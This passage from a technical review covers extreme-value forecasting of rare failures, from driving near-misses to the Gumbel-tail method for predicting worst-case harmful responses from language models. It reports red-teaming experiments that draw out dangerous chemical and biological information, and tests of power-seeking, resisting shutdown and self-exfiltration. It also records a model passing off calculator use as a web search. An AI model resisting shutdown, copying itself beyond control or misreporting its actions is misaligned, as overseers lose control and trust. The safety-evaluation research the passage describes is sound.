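Later researchers applied the theory to the errors models make on ordinary inputs, which are more relevant to how often a system will fail in use. Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, studied regression models, which predict a number rather than a label. They split a dataset at random into training and validation sets, trained a model, and recorded its largest validation error. After repeating this many times, they fitted the limiting distribution for maxima to the recorded errors.

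One dataset held measurements from 442 people with diabetes, and the model predicted how far the disease would progress. Its average error was 44.9, but Michelucci and Venturini estimated that the largest error would stay below 177.2 "in 95% of cases". Each case is a whole validation set of about 90 patients, so about one validation set in 20, not one prediction in 20, would contain an error above 177.2.

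Their second example, a model of life expectancy across countries, contains a mistake. They report a 95% limit of 25.6 years for the largest error, compared with an average error of 2.8 years. But their fitted parameters (location 18.2, scale 1.56 and ξ = −0.296) imply that no error can exceed 23.5 years. The correct 95% limit for those parameters is 21.3 years. Reversing the sign of ξ gives 25.6, so they probably mixed up two conventions for writing the formula.

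Repeated splitting also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The 95% interval for ξ in the diabetes data runs only from −0.330 to −0.320, but all the maxima come from the same 442 patients. A few hard-to-predict patients will produce the largest error again and again. More splits can't show how badly the model would do on a kind of patient missing from the data.

In *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, Junike and Oesting (2025) trained a network to imitate a slow program that prices American put options, contracts that give the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. This gave them a much better way to check their estimates, because the program could price any contract and they could therefore measure the network's error on as many new contracts as they liked.

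The inputs came from a limited range and the network's output varies continuously, so the error must have a maximum and ξ can't be positive. Standard estimates of ξ may still come out positive. Junike and Oesting avoided this by first estimating the endpoint x* from the largest errors. With the errors in descending order, their estimate of ξ is the average over the top k of

ln[(x* − xᵢ) / (x* − xₖ₊₁)]

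Each of the top k errors is closer to the endpoint than the threshold xₖ₊₁ is, so every logarithm is negative. The method is the Hill estimator applied to 1/(x* − x), with the sign reversed.

They applied it to 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts, using the 270 largest errors in each, and compared the results with all ten million errors pooled together. The estimates were accurate for errors that occur between 0.25% and 0.01% of the time, but became unreliable for rarer errors because the endpoint was too uncertain. About ten errors in a test set of 100,000 are larger than the 0.01% level, so the estimates failed within the range of the observed data. If this happens on a smooth pricing problem with a known maximum, there is little reason to trust the method for one-in-a-billion errors.

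*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, October 2026) used a similar endpoint estimate to set a decision threshold for classifiers that must almost never miss a positive case, such as a patient with cancer. If a high score suggests good health, the next cancer patient may still score slightly higher than every known one. Gruffaz and colleagues therefore add a safety margin to the highest score among known cancer patients, and clear only patients who score above the total. They calculate the margin from about the √N₁ highest scores among the N₁ known positive cases.

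If a statistical test indicates that ξ is negative, the margin extends to the estimated endpoint. If ξ appears to be zero, the margin is −β ln(1 − Q), where β is the average amount by which the top scores exceed their threshold and Q is a confidence level that the user chooses. The method assumes that the tail is not heavy, because a heavy tail would make the margin so wide that the classifier might clear nobody.

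Gruffaz and colleagues tested the method on two large datasets, about credit-card fraud and corruption, and two small ones from cancer screening. They compared methods by the number of negative cases correctly cleared for each positive case missed. A version of the method that sets thresholds on individual features had the best average result on three of the four datasets.

These datasets are too small to confirm that the method achieves its target miss rate of below 1/N₁. The fraud data contain 492 positive cases, so the target is a rate below 0.2%. By the rule of three, even detecting all 492 in a test would only show that the rate is below about 0.6%. Gruffaz and colleagues say that their theoretical assumptions are difficult and sometimes impossible to verify, and that the target rate is best read as a guiding principle. The method is also sensitive to labelling errors, since one healthy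 patient wrongly recorded as having cancer can move the threshold a long way.

### From near-misses to crashes

All these methods assess a model after training, although other researchers have built tail constraints into reinforcement learning. Assessment is especially hard for automated vehicles, because crashes are rare and test driving is slow. But the vehicles' sensors also record how close each near-miss came to a crash.

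*On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) requires a risk score that reflects how close an accident is at every moment and has a definite value at which a collision happens or becomes unavoidable. The tester fits a tail to the most dangerous moments on record and extends it to that value to estimate the probability of a collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near-misses alone does not show how likely a crash is.

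An obvious candidate is the time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody reacts. However, the same time can mean very different levels of danger. A car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² must brake at that maximum to stop if it is travelling at 20 m/s and is 25 metres from a stationary obstacle. At 5 m/s and 6.25 metres, it needs only a quarter of that deceleration, yet the time to collision is 1.25 seconds in both cases. Once braking can no longer prevent the crash, the time falls to zero whatever the driver does. The values in this final stretch have little to do with the driving that produced the near-misses, so there is no good reason to expect the fitted tail to describe them.

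The alternative is to measure the braking needed to avoid a crash as a share of the braking available. This share reaches 1 when braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that a measure based on unavoidable collisions gave more robust results than one based on the collision itself. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, also found that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions.

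In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) tested whether such estimates are realistic, using 250,000 km of driving by humans, for whom crash statistics exist. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below about 12 per million km. By extrapolating from near-misses, they could estimate the rate of rear-end collisions instead of only setting an upper limit, and they judged the estimate reasonable in relation to the crash statistics.

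The agreement is encouraging but not a strict test. Åsljung reports that two ways of fitting the tail led to somewhat different conclusions. When the fit used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers. That explanation may well be right, but it means that a result close to the national average and a result well below it could both count as confirmation.

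Other researchers have since applied the approach to data from automated vehicles. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* used peaks over threshold on data from three locations in the United States and Singapore, and estimated 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million km. At that rate, a fleet would hit 230 to 370 pedestrians over 100 million km, so crash records from a large fleet could test the estimate.

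Some studies use the vehicles mainly as moving sensors to find out how dangerous particular roads are. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used sensor data from the driverless taxi operator Waymo to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, extended this work to whole road corridors and added near-misses with roadside objects.

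Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed monitoring a fleet's near-misses after release, so that the operator can act before enough crashes have happened to reveal a problem. In a simulated test, this monitoring significantly reduced the risk of releasing an unsafe system, compared with counting crashes.

The method relies on crashes being more extreme versions of near-misses. Many rear-end collisions are, since a driver who often brakes a little late will occasionally brake much too late. But with a hidden fault, such as a camera that fails to recognise a rare object, the vehicle doesn't brake at all. If the risk score comes from the same camera, it will stay low until impact. The 250,000 km of human driving could not test for this kind of failure.

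## How can a language model's worst responses be forecast from a small test?

For a chatbot, the equivalent of a near-miss is a query that got a harmless response but had an unusually high chance of getting a harmful one. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a way to extrapolate from such queries. Their Gumbel-tail method uses the ten highest scores from an evaluation set of, say, 1,000 queries to forecast the highest score among 100,000.

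### From responses to scores

The tester begins by measuring each query's elicitation probability, p. The direct method is to draw many responses to the query and count how many show the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses per query, and 500 if fewer than ten queries had shown the behaviour by then. At 500 responses per query, testing 1,000 queries requires half a million responses, and that is still too few per query to distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero.

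For most of their experiments on dangerous information, they instead wrote one sentence that revealed it and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. They multiplied the probabilities of the sentence's successive word fragments, each given the query and the fragments before it. A single pass through the model gives all of these probabilities, so the tester can measure sentence probabilities far below one in a billion. But a model can reveal the same fact in many other words, so the chance of a harmful answer is higher than the probability of that one sentence. They also measured the probability of a single key word, given the query and the start of the sentence. This takes equally little computation and gives higher values, but it corresponds to a real attack only if the attacker can write the beginning of the model's response.

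The next step converts each probability into what they call an elicitation score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

(This ψ is unrelated to the scale parameter ψ in the formula for maxima.) A higher p always gives a higher ψ, so the queries rank in the same order by ψ as by p.

| Elicitation probability p | Score ψ |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | −3.03 |
| 1 in a million | −2.63 |
| 1% | −1.53 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
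| 99% | 4.60 |

ψ has no upper limit, so a straight line in ψ can rise forever and still convert back into a probability no greater than 1. When a harmful response is almost certain, each increase of 1 in ψ cuts the chance of a harmless one by a factor of about 2.7.

### Fitting and extending the line

With the scores in hand, the tester does the following:

1. Sort the m scores from highest to lowest.
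2. Estimate the survival function at the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors in ln S.
4. Find the score at which the line reaches ln(1/n).
5. Convert that score back into a probability.

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The formula for the forecast follows from the definition of the tail quantile Q(n), the score that one query in n exceeds. Since S(Q(n)) = 1/n,

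ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed, and Schwarzer and Niekum give it correctly. The paper's calculations probably used the correct sign, because the wrong one would push many forecasts close to 100%.

To get back to probabilities, let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Reversing the transformation gives p(n) = exp(−e^(−Q(n))), so

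−ln p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law between n and the negative logarithm of p. The probability p can't itself keep growing as a power of n, because it would eventually exceed 1.

Suppose that a test of 1,000 queries gives a slope of a = −1.5 and that the line puts the one-in-1,000 score at ψ = −1.5, which is a probability of about 1.1%. Substituting these values into the equation for the line gives b = −ln 1,000 − 2.25, or about −9.16. For 100,000 queries, where ln n is about 11.51, the forecast is

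Q(100,000) = (11.51 − 9.16)/1.5 ≈ 1.57

which is a probability of about 81%. The worst query in the test would have drawn the harmful response about once in 90 attempts, but the worst in deployment would draw it about four times in five.

| One query in | Score on the line | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.04 | about 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −1.50 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 38% |
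| 100,000 | 1.57 | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.11 | 96% |

The top row is roughly where the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores would lie. No practical number of sampled responses could measure a probability of one in a billion, so in a case like this the tester would have to calculate the probabilities directly to fit the line. If the tester has to sample, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, because only the top ten scores affect the line.

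The choice of which variable to predict in step 3 also raises the forecast. The method fits a line that predicts ln S from the score, then solves it for the score. A tester could instead fit a line that predicts the score from ln S. Schwarzer and Niekum show that both lines pass through the average of the ten points, but that the original method's scores rise faster with rarity unless the points lie exactly on a line. The original method's rate equals the alternative's rate divided by the squared correlation between the scores and ln S. If that squared correlation were 0.9 in the example, the alternative line would forecast 73% for 100,000 queries rather than 81%.

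### Three measures of deployment risk

The tail quantiles lead to forecasts of all three of the paper's measures of risk. For worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries, the forecast is simply p(n), or 81% in the example. But the actual maximum depends on which queries happen to arrive. As Angell and colleagues note, the chance that at least one of n independent queries scores above x is

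1 − (1 − S(x))^n

At x = Q(n) this probability is about 63%, so the worst query will usually be somewhat worse than p(n) even when the tester knows the tail exactly. If the line in the example were exactly right, the worst of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability between 65% and 97% in 90% of deployments.

Angell and colleagues estimated S(x) in this formula from an evaluation set, using 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the risk from the other 70%, a deployment set little more than twice as large. For a deployment a hundred times larger, the scores that matter are mostly higher than any observed in the evaluation set, and a simple count would estimate S(x) as zero for those scores.

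Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. To forecast it, the tester reads the line in the other direction, finding the n′ at which p(n′) = τ. The frequency is then 1/n′, which works out as

e^b × (−ln τ)^(−a)

With τ at one half, the example gives about one query in 16,400, or about six in a deployment of 100,000. Jones and colleagues propose using the same calculation as a warning during deployment, by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and forecasting from the line how much longer the system can run at low risk.

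Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single response. It depends on every query rather than only the worst. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulating a deployment. For each of the n queries, they draw a random number between 0 and 1, which sets the query's rank in the distribution. If the rank falls within the range of the evaluation set, they use the measured elicitation probability at that rank. If the query is rarer than one in m, they take the value from the line. They then calculate the chance of at least one failure from all n probabilities.

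If the line in the example holds for every query with an appreciable chance of failure, the average elicitation probability is about 0.00014. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would then have an 87% chance of finding no failures, although 100,000 uses would produce about 14. About 97% of those failures would come from queries above the one-in-1,000 score, and the test would contain only about one such query.

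Aggregate risk can also be high when no single query is especially dangerous. A second model's line might pass through the same one-in-1,000 point but have a slope of −6. Its scores would rise much more slowly as queries get rarer, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is only 12%. But its scores would also fall more slowly below that point. One query in 100 would have an elicitation probability above 0.14%, whereas the corresponding threshold for the first model is one in a billion. Across 100,000 uses, these moderate risks add up to about nine expected failures and a more than 99.9% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. An attacker who sends enough different queries will eventually get the information, even if no query produces it reliably.

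Both models would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 uses, and the second would produce nearly two-thirds as many failures as the first. A developer who looked only at worst-query risk would still rate the second model as far safer. The models also need different remedies, because blocking a handful of queries would substantially reduce the first model's failures but hardly affect the second's.

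### Why expect a straight line?

In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare their forecast to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. Such a prediction can fail, because many lakes in summer have a layer, the thermocline, where the temperature drops suddenly, and readings taken above it don't reveal the drop. The forecast for a language model also depends on the pattern continuing, and the paper gives two reasons to expect that it will.

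One argument for the straight line is an analogy with the training of language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss falls as a power of its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss is the average of −ln p over the fragments of real text that the model has to predict, and the elicitation score is built from the same kind of quantity. Picking the worst of n queries also resembles optimization, because a larger n tends to give a higher p. If each extra query acts like a little more training, −ln p for the worst query should fall as a power of n, which gives the straight line in ψ.

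This argument is suggestive at best. Training uses each error to improve the model, whereas random queries are drawn independently, so later queries are no more likely to score high than earlier ones. How fast the maximum score rises depends entirely on the distribution of scores, and the analogy gives no reason to expect a particular distribution.

The training curves are not quite straight either. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss remains however large the model becomes. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the fitted curve should therefore bend even on logarithmic axes. For six Pythia models, leaving out this irreducible loss changed the estimated exponent by nearly a factor of two.

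Elicitation probabilities can have a similar limit. If a model can express a harmful fact in two equally likely ways and the tester measures only one of them, p can't exceed 50% however effective the query is, and ψ can't exceed 0.37. The line in the worked example passes that level at one query in 16,400. For rarer queries, every forecast of p would be too high, even though the model would be revealing the fact almost every time.

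The paper's other reason comes from the limit theorem for maxima. When the tail shape ξ is zero, the limit is the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name. If the scores themselves follow a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, their survival function is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

For large x the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small. So S(x) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β), and

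ln S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

This is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The derivation is sound for Gumbel-distributed scores. Jones and colleagues then extend it to any distribution whose maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, but the argument for this extension is weaker.

The theorem allows bounded and heavy tails as well as exponential ones, so it gives no reason to set ξ to zero for ψ. Even if ξ is zero, the curve of ln S may be straight only over a short range. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) states the theorem for exceedances with a scale σ(u) that can change with the threshold u. Near u, ln S has a slope of about −1/σ(u), so the slope keeps changing if σ(u) does.

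The normal and lognormal distributions both have Gumbel limits, but extrapolating along a straight line overestimates the extreme values of the first and underestimates those of the second. For a standard normal distribution, a line through the exact one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values, plotted against the logarithm of rarity, predicts a one-in-100,000 value of 4.62, while the true value is 4.26. For the lognormal distribution whose logarithm is standard normal, the same procedure predicts 45, while the true value is 71. The theorem guarantees that the error of a hundredfold extrapolation becomes small, relative to the local scale, once the evaluation set is large enough, but it doesn't establish whether 1,000 queries are enough.

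Statisticians have studied this problem outside machine learning. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* examines an estimator that assumes an exponential tail, and shows that distributions with Gumbel limits fall into three groups according to the conditions under which the error vanishes. *On the extrapolation limits of extreme-value theory for risk management* likewise concludes that extrapolation under a Gumbel limit can be "greatly limited", depending on the distribution.

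The forecast assumes that ψ has an exponential tail and that the ten highest scores already lie on the tail's straight part. The better evidence for this is empirical. When Jones and colleagues plotted elicitation probabilities measured by repeated sampling, many of the tails looked roughly straight, but not all. They suggest that future forecasts should test which type of extreme value distribution fits best instead of always assuming a Gumbel tail.

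### Ten scores or all of them?

Fitting a line to ten scores leaves 99% of a 1,000-query test unused. To see whether that is worthwhile, Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline that uses every score. The baseline assumes that ψ is normally distributed, or equivalently that −ln p is lognormal. The tester calculates the mean and standard deviation of all m scores, and the forecast is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

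This makes the forecast depend mostly on ordinary queries. Suppose the 1,000 scores in the worked example have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average query then has an elicitation probability of around 10^−24, and the one-in-1,000 score of −1.5 is five standard deviations above the mean. The expected maximum of 100,000 normal draws is about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, or −1.8, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.2%. The baseline would therefore forecast a lower risk for the worst of 100,000 queries than the tester had already measured among 1,000.

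A normal distribution fits the highest of those scores badly, and fitting it to all thousand does little to correct this, because the top ten barely affect the mean and standard deviation. The Gumbel-tail method avoids this error by using only the highest scores, and its forecasts were more accurate in most of the paper's comparisons.

A forecast based on only ten scores is sensitive to chance. Even if the tail were exactly exponential and the more efficient averaging formula replaced the fitted line, the forecast of ψ for 100,000 queries would have a standard error of about 1.5. Lowering ψ by one standard error would change the forecast of 81% to 41%, and raising it by one would change the forecast to 95%.

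## How accurate have these forecasts been?

To measure the error in such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated many more queries than a normal test would use. They made each forecast from a small evaluation sample of those queries and compared it with the results for a much larger sample representing deployment. Both samples came from the same source, so they differed only in size.

### Requests for dangerous information

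The largest experiment covered 19 topics, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. For each topic, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out one dangerous fact. They discarded any query that already contained the answer's key word, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They measured elicitation probabilities on four Anthropic models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, which is trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

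For worst-query risk, each topic's queries were divided into non-overlapping pairs of sets, each with an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. A topic's 100,000 queries are enough for about nine deployment sets of 10,000, but only one of 50,000 or more. Each forecast for the largest deployment sizes therefore had at most 76 trials, one for each combination of topic and model.

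The main measure of accuracy was the log error, the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value. A log error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 10, and 2 means a factor of 100. The table compares the Gumbel-tail method with the log-normal baseline, which uses all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail log error | As a factor | Log-normal log error | As a factor |
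|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | about 50 | 2.4 | about 250 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | about 6 | 3.7 | about 5,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | about 20 | 2.5 | about 300 |

The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better on all three, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. If the worst query's true elicitation probability were one in a million, a forecast with that error would be either one in 20,000 or one in 50 million. The absolute errors were small, averaging less than two percentage points, because the forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence, which was usually tiny.

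Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all combinations of evaluation and deployment size, and 86% of the time when forecasting from evaluations of 900 queries to deployments of 90,000. They quote the 86% figure in their summary for general readers. At every evaluation size, the average error was lower for deployments of 90,000 queries than for deployments of 80,000, even though a longer extrapolation should be harder. This may be because the key-word filter left some topics with too few queries to fill the largest deployment sets, so those averages cover fewer topics. The 72% figure is the better guide to the method's general reliability.

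Some of the forecasts were far off. If 72% of them had a log error below 1 and the overall average was 1.67, the other 28% must have had an average log error of at least 3.4, which is a factor of about 2,500.

The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 evaluation queries to a factor of about 22 with 1,000. This makes sense because the ten highest of 1,000 scores lie further into the tail than the ten highest of 100, which include some fairly ordinary queries. The log-normal baseline hardly improved with more data.

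The two methods also tended to err in different directions. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal forecast in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous, since they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. But the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate partly because of how it fits the line. Schwarzer and Niekum show that its forecasts from ten scores are too high on average even when the tail is exactly exponential. They argue that a developer shouldn't treat this bias as a safety margin, because its size varies with the tail and with the length of the forecast.

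For behaviour frequency, the researchers used the probability of the key word alone, given the start of the sentence. They forecast the share of queries for which this probability would exceed a threshold between 10% and 90%. They included only cases where the true share was below one in m, so an evaluation set of m queries would often contain no query that exceeded the threshold. The forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average.

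They repeated these forecasts with 1,000 random evaluation sets per topic. Averaging the logarithms of the forecasts across those sets reduced the error from a factor of six to about 2.4, which means that much of the error came from random sampling of the queries. A developer normally has only one evaluation set and can't do this averaging. The number of repetitions also overstates the evidence, because every evaluation set for a topic came from the same pool of queries. If the tail had an unusual shape on one topic, all 1,000 sets would share it.

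The test of aggregate risk used evaluation sets of 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 500,000. The average log error rose only slightly with deployment size, from 1.14 to 1.36. But the researchers built every deployment by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so even the largest couldn't contain a query rarer or more dangerous than those already in the pool.

### Harmful answers in any wording

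Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on whole responses instead of fixed sentences. They sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the topic's key word. This measure is closer to the real risk, although a response can contain the word without giving usable instructions. They kept only topics on which no query in an initial sample of 100 had an elicitation probability of 50% or more. The test used 10,000 queries, and they used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployment sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

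The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. This isn't comparable to the factor of 50 in the main experiment, because the probabilities here were much higher, and a probability near 1 leaves little room for a large log error. For example, a forecast of 60% when the truth is 95% has a log error of only 0.2. The average absolute error is more informative, but the paper reports it as 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix.

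A simple alternative is to assume that the worst query in deployment will be no worse than the worst one in the evaluation set. Forecasts made this way had an average log error of 0.47 and an absolute error of 0.29, so extrapolating was more accurate.

Forecasts matter most to a developer when no evaluation query reached 50% but a deployment query did. The method forecast a value above 50% in 75% of these cases. Jones and colleagues don't report how often it gave a false alarm, forecasting a value above 50% when no deployment query exceeded that level, so a developer can't tell how seriously to take a warning.

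### Power-seeking and self-preservation

The method doesn't require a hostile user. In another experiment, the queries were system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model when setting it up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of them, for assistants in 21 fields such as sales and medicine and with 15 tones. Under each prompt, the same model answered questions with two options, one of them misaligned. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 were about self-preservation (for example, whether to resist a temporary shutdown) and 33 were about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights or important information outside its developer's control. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model would choose the misaligned option.

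Across all questions, the average absolute error for worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. But these averages include questions on which some system prompt in the evaluation set had already pushed the misaligned option above 50%, so the developer would know about the problem without a forecast. On the remaining questions, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, a much smaller advantage.

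The researchers also combined the answers to random sets of ten questions into overall scores for each trait. The two methods forecast these scores about equally well, with absolute errors of 0.07 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.06 for the baseline. The Gumbel-tail method was still much better at forecasting how many system prompts would push the misaligned option above 50%. It was off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the baseline was off by a factor of more than 12,000.

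Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations. The experiment therefore supports using the method to extrapolate probabilities, but it is weak evidence about whether a deployed model would seek power.

### Choosing a model to search for failures

The last experiment tested whether the forecasts could guide a practical decision in automated red-teaming, where one model writes queries designed to make another misbehave. A tester with a fixed budget can buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer, usually better queries from an expensive one. Jones and colleagues took a small sample of queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that each Sonnet query costs 10 to 100 times as much. They then forecast which model would produce the single most dangerous query for the same money.

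The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%, so the forecasts led to about 20 more correct choices. In many settings the two models did about equally well, so a wrong choice made little difference. When the true results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, although the paper gives no baseline for those cases.

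Jones and colleagues also found that the forecasts tended to be slightly too high and that this bias grew with the length of the extrapolation. The cheap model's forecast always extrapolates further, because the same budget buys more queries to that model, so the bias would tend to favour it.

### How far the results reach

All of these tests were much smaller than a real deployment. The longest forecast of worst-query risk ran from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that at this scale a developer could in principle evaluate the whole deployment set instead of forecasting. They chose it because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive.

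The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This seems too optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, compared with two for going from 1,000 to 100,000. In the earlier worked example, the standard error of the forecast score would grow from about 1.5 to about 3.4 even if the tail stayed exactly exponential. If the tail bends, the resulting error could also build up over four more orders of magnitude, and none of the experiments could have detected a bend beyond 100,000 queries.

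The forecasts do not include uncertainty intervals, which Jones and colleagues list as future work. With an interval, a developer could see whether a forecast of 10% is compatible with a true value of 90%. Researchers could also test the method more strictly by checking whether 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. The published average errors can serve as a rough substitute, but only for models and queries like those in the experiments.

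For each topic, one model wrote all of those queries from the same basic instruction, so they came from a narrow source. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the regular pattern in the highest scores may reflect the spread of prompts in the dataset more than the responses of the model under test. If so, accurate forecasts for one source of queries don't guarantee accurate forecasts for another. Jones and colleagues did not test any distribution shift, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers as real attackers do.

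Most of the results also use a single sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. Angell and colleagues judged whole answers instead, and their predictions for unseen queries were close to the measured risks. But they randomly split a set of queries containing 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had paraphrases in the evaluation set. Their test shows that risk estimates can carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting the risk from requests unlike any in the evaluation set.

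### Replication and use by developers

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on models released in 2026. Schwarzer and Niekum ran the closest independent test, on eleven open-weight models, and found that the forecast was too low for all of them on real user prompts. They chose not to repeat the dangerous-information experiment because doing so would have required releasing material that could help people do harm.

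In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied rare behaviour in two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they used sampling instead of extrapolation, measured excessively long responses rather than dangerous ones, and generated their prompts artificially. They say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

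There is also no public sign that a developer has used extreme value theory in a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. At least one developer, OpenAI, forecasts failure rates before release by a different method, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent user conversations, removes the old model's last response from each and has the new model write a replacement. The share of replacements that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

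Nobody appears to have checked a forecast based on extreme value theory against real use, but OpenAI has checked forecasts made by simulating deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and fixed their predictions before looking at the results. Across several GPT-5-series models, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

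The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The behaviour was using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The forecasts did not beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, except on behaviours whose rates changed substantially. For those behaviours, the forecasts were closer in 8 of 11 cases.

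OpenAI's median error, a factor of 1.5, is much smaller than the Gumbel-tail method's typical factor of 50, but OpenAI's task is easier because its method counts failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, a behaviour at that limit would occur 90,000 times a week. For anything rarer, OpenAI relies on adversarial testing and separate analysis of tail risks.

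## When do the forecasts go wrong?

In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, the forecast of worst-query risk was too high about twice as often as it was too low. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the same method to real user prompts, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. Their May 2026 paper gives a formula for the forecast error that can account for both results.

### Three sources of error

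The formula compares the forecast with the highest score that actually occurs among the n deployment queries. A positive error means that the forecast was too high:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ T + C − G

T is the rank term, C the curvature term and G the occupancy term. The sizes of T and C depend on how steeply scores rise as queries get rarer. Let s be the slope of the tail quantile Q(n) against ln n at n = m, which is about as far as an evaluation set of m queries reaches into the tail. At that point, the score rises by s when queries become about 2.7 times rarer. In the earlier worked example, the line had a slope of a = −1.5, so s was 1/1.5, or 0.67.

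The rank term is sampling noise equal to s × Z, where Z is a random number that depends on which queries land in the two sets. Z has the same distribution for every model, because that distribution depends only on the number of scores k used for the line, the ratio n/m, and the rarity assigned to each of those scores in the method.

The curvature term depends on the model. It is proportional to the negative of the rate at which the slope changes at n = m, so it is zero if the tail is straight. The occupancy term matters when the deployment set contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. G is then the amount by which the highest score among those queries exceeds the highest score among all other deployment queries, or zero if it doesn't.

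The formula leaves out a remainder, which becomes negligible relative to s as the evaluation set grows if the tail is exponential or lognormal. For power-law and bounded tails, the remainder stays about as large as the rank term however many queries the tester uses.

### Why the line is usually too steep

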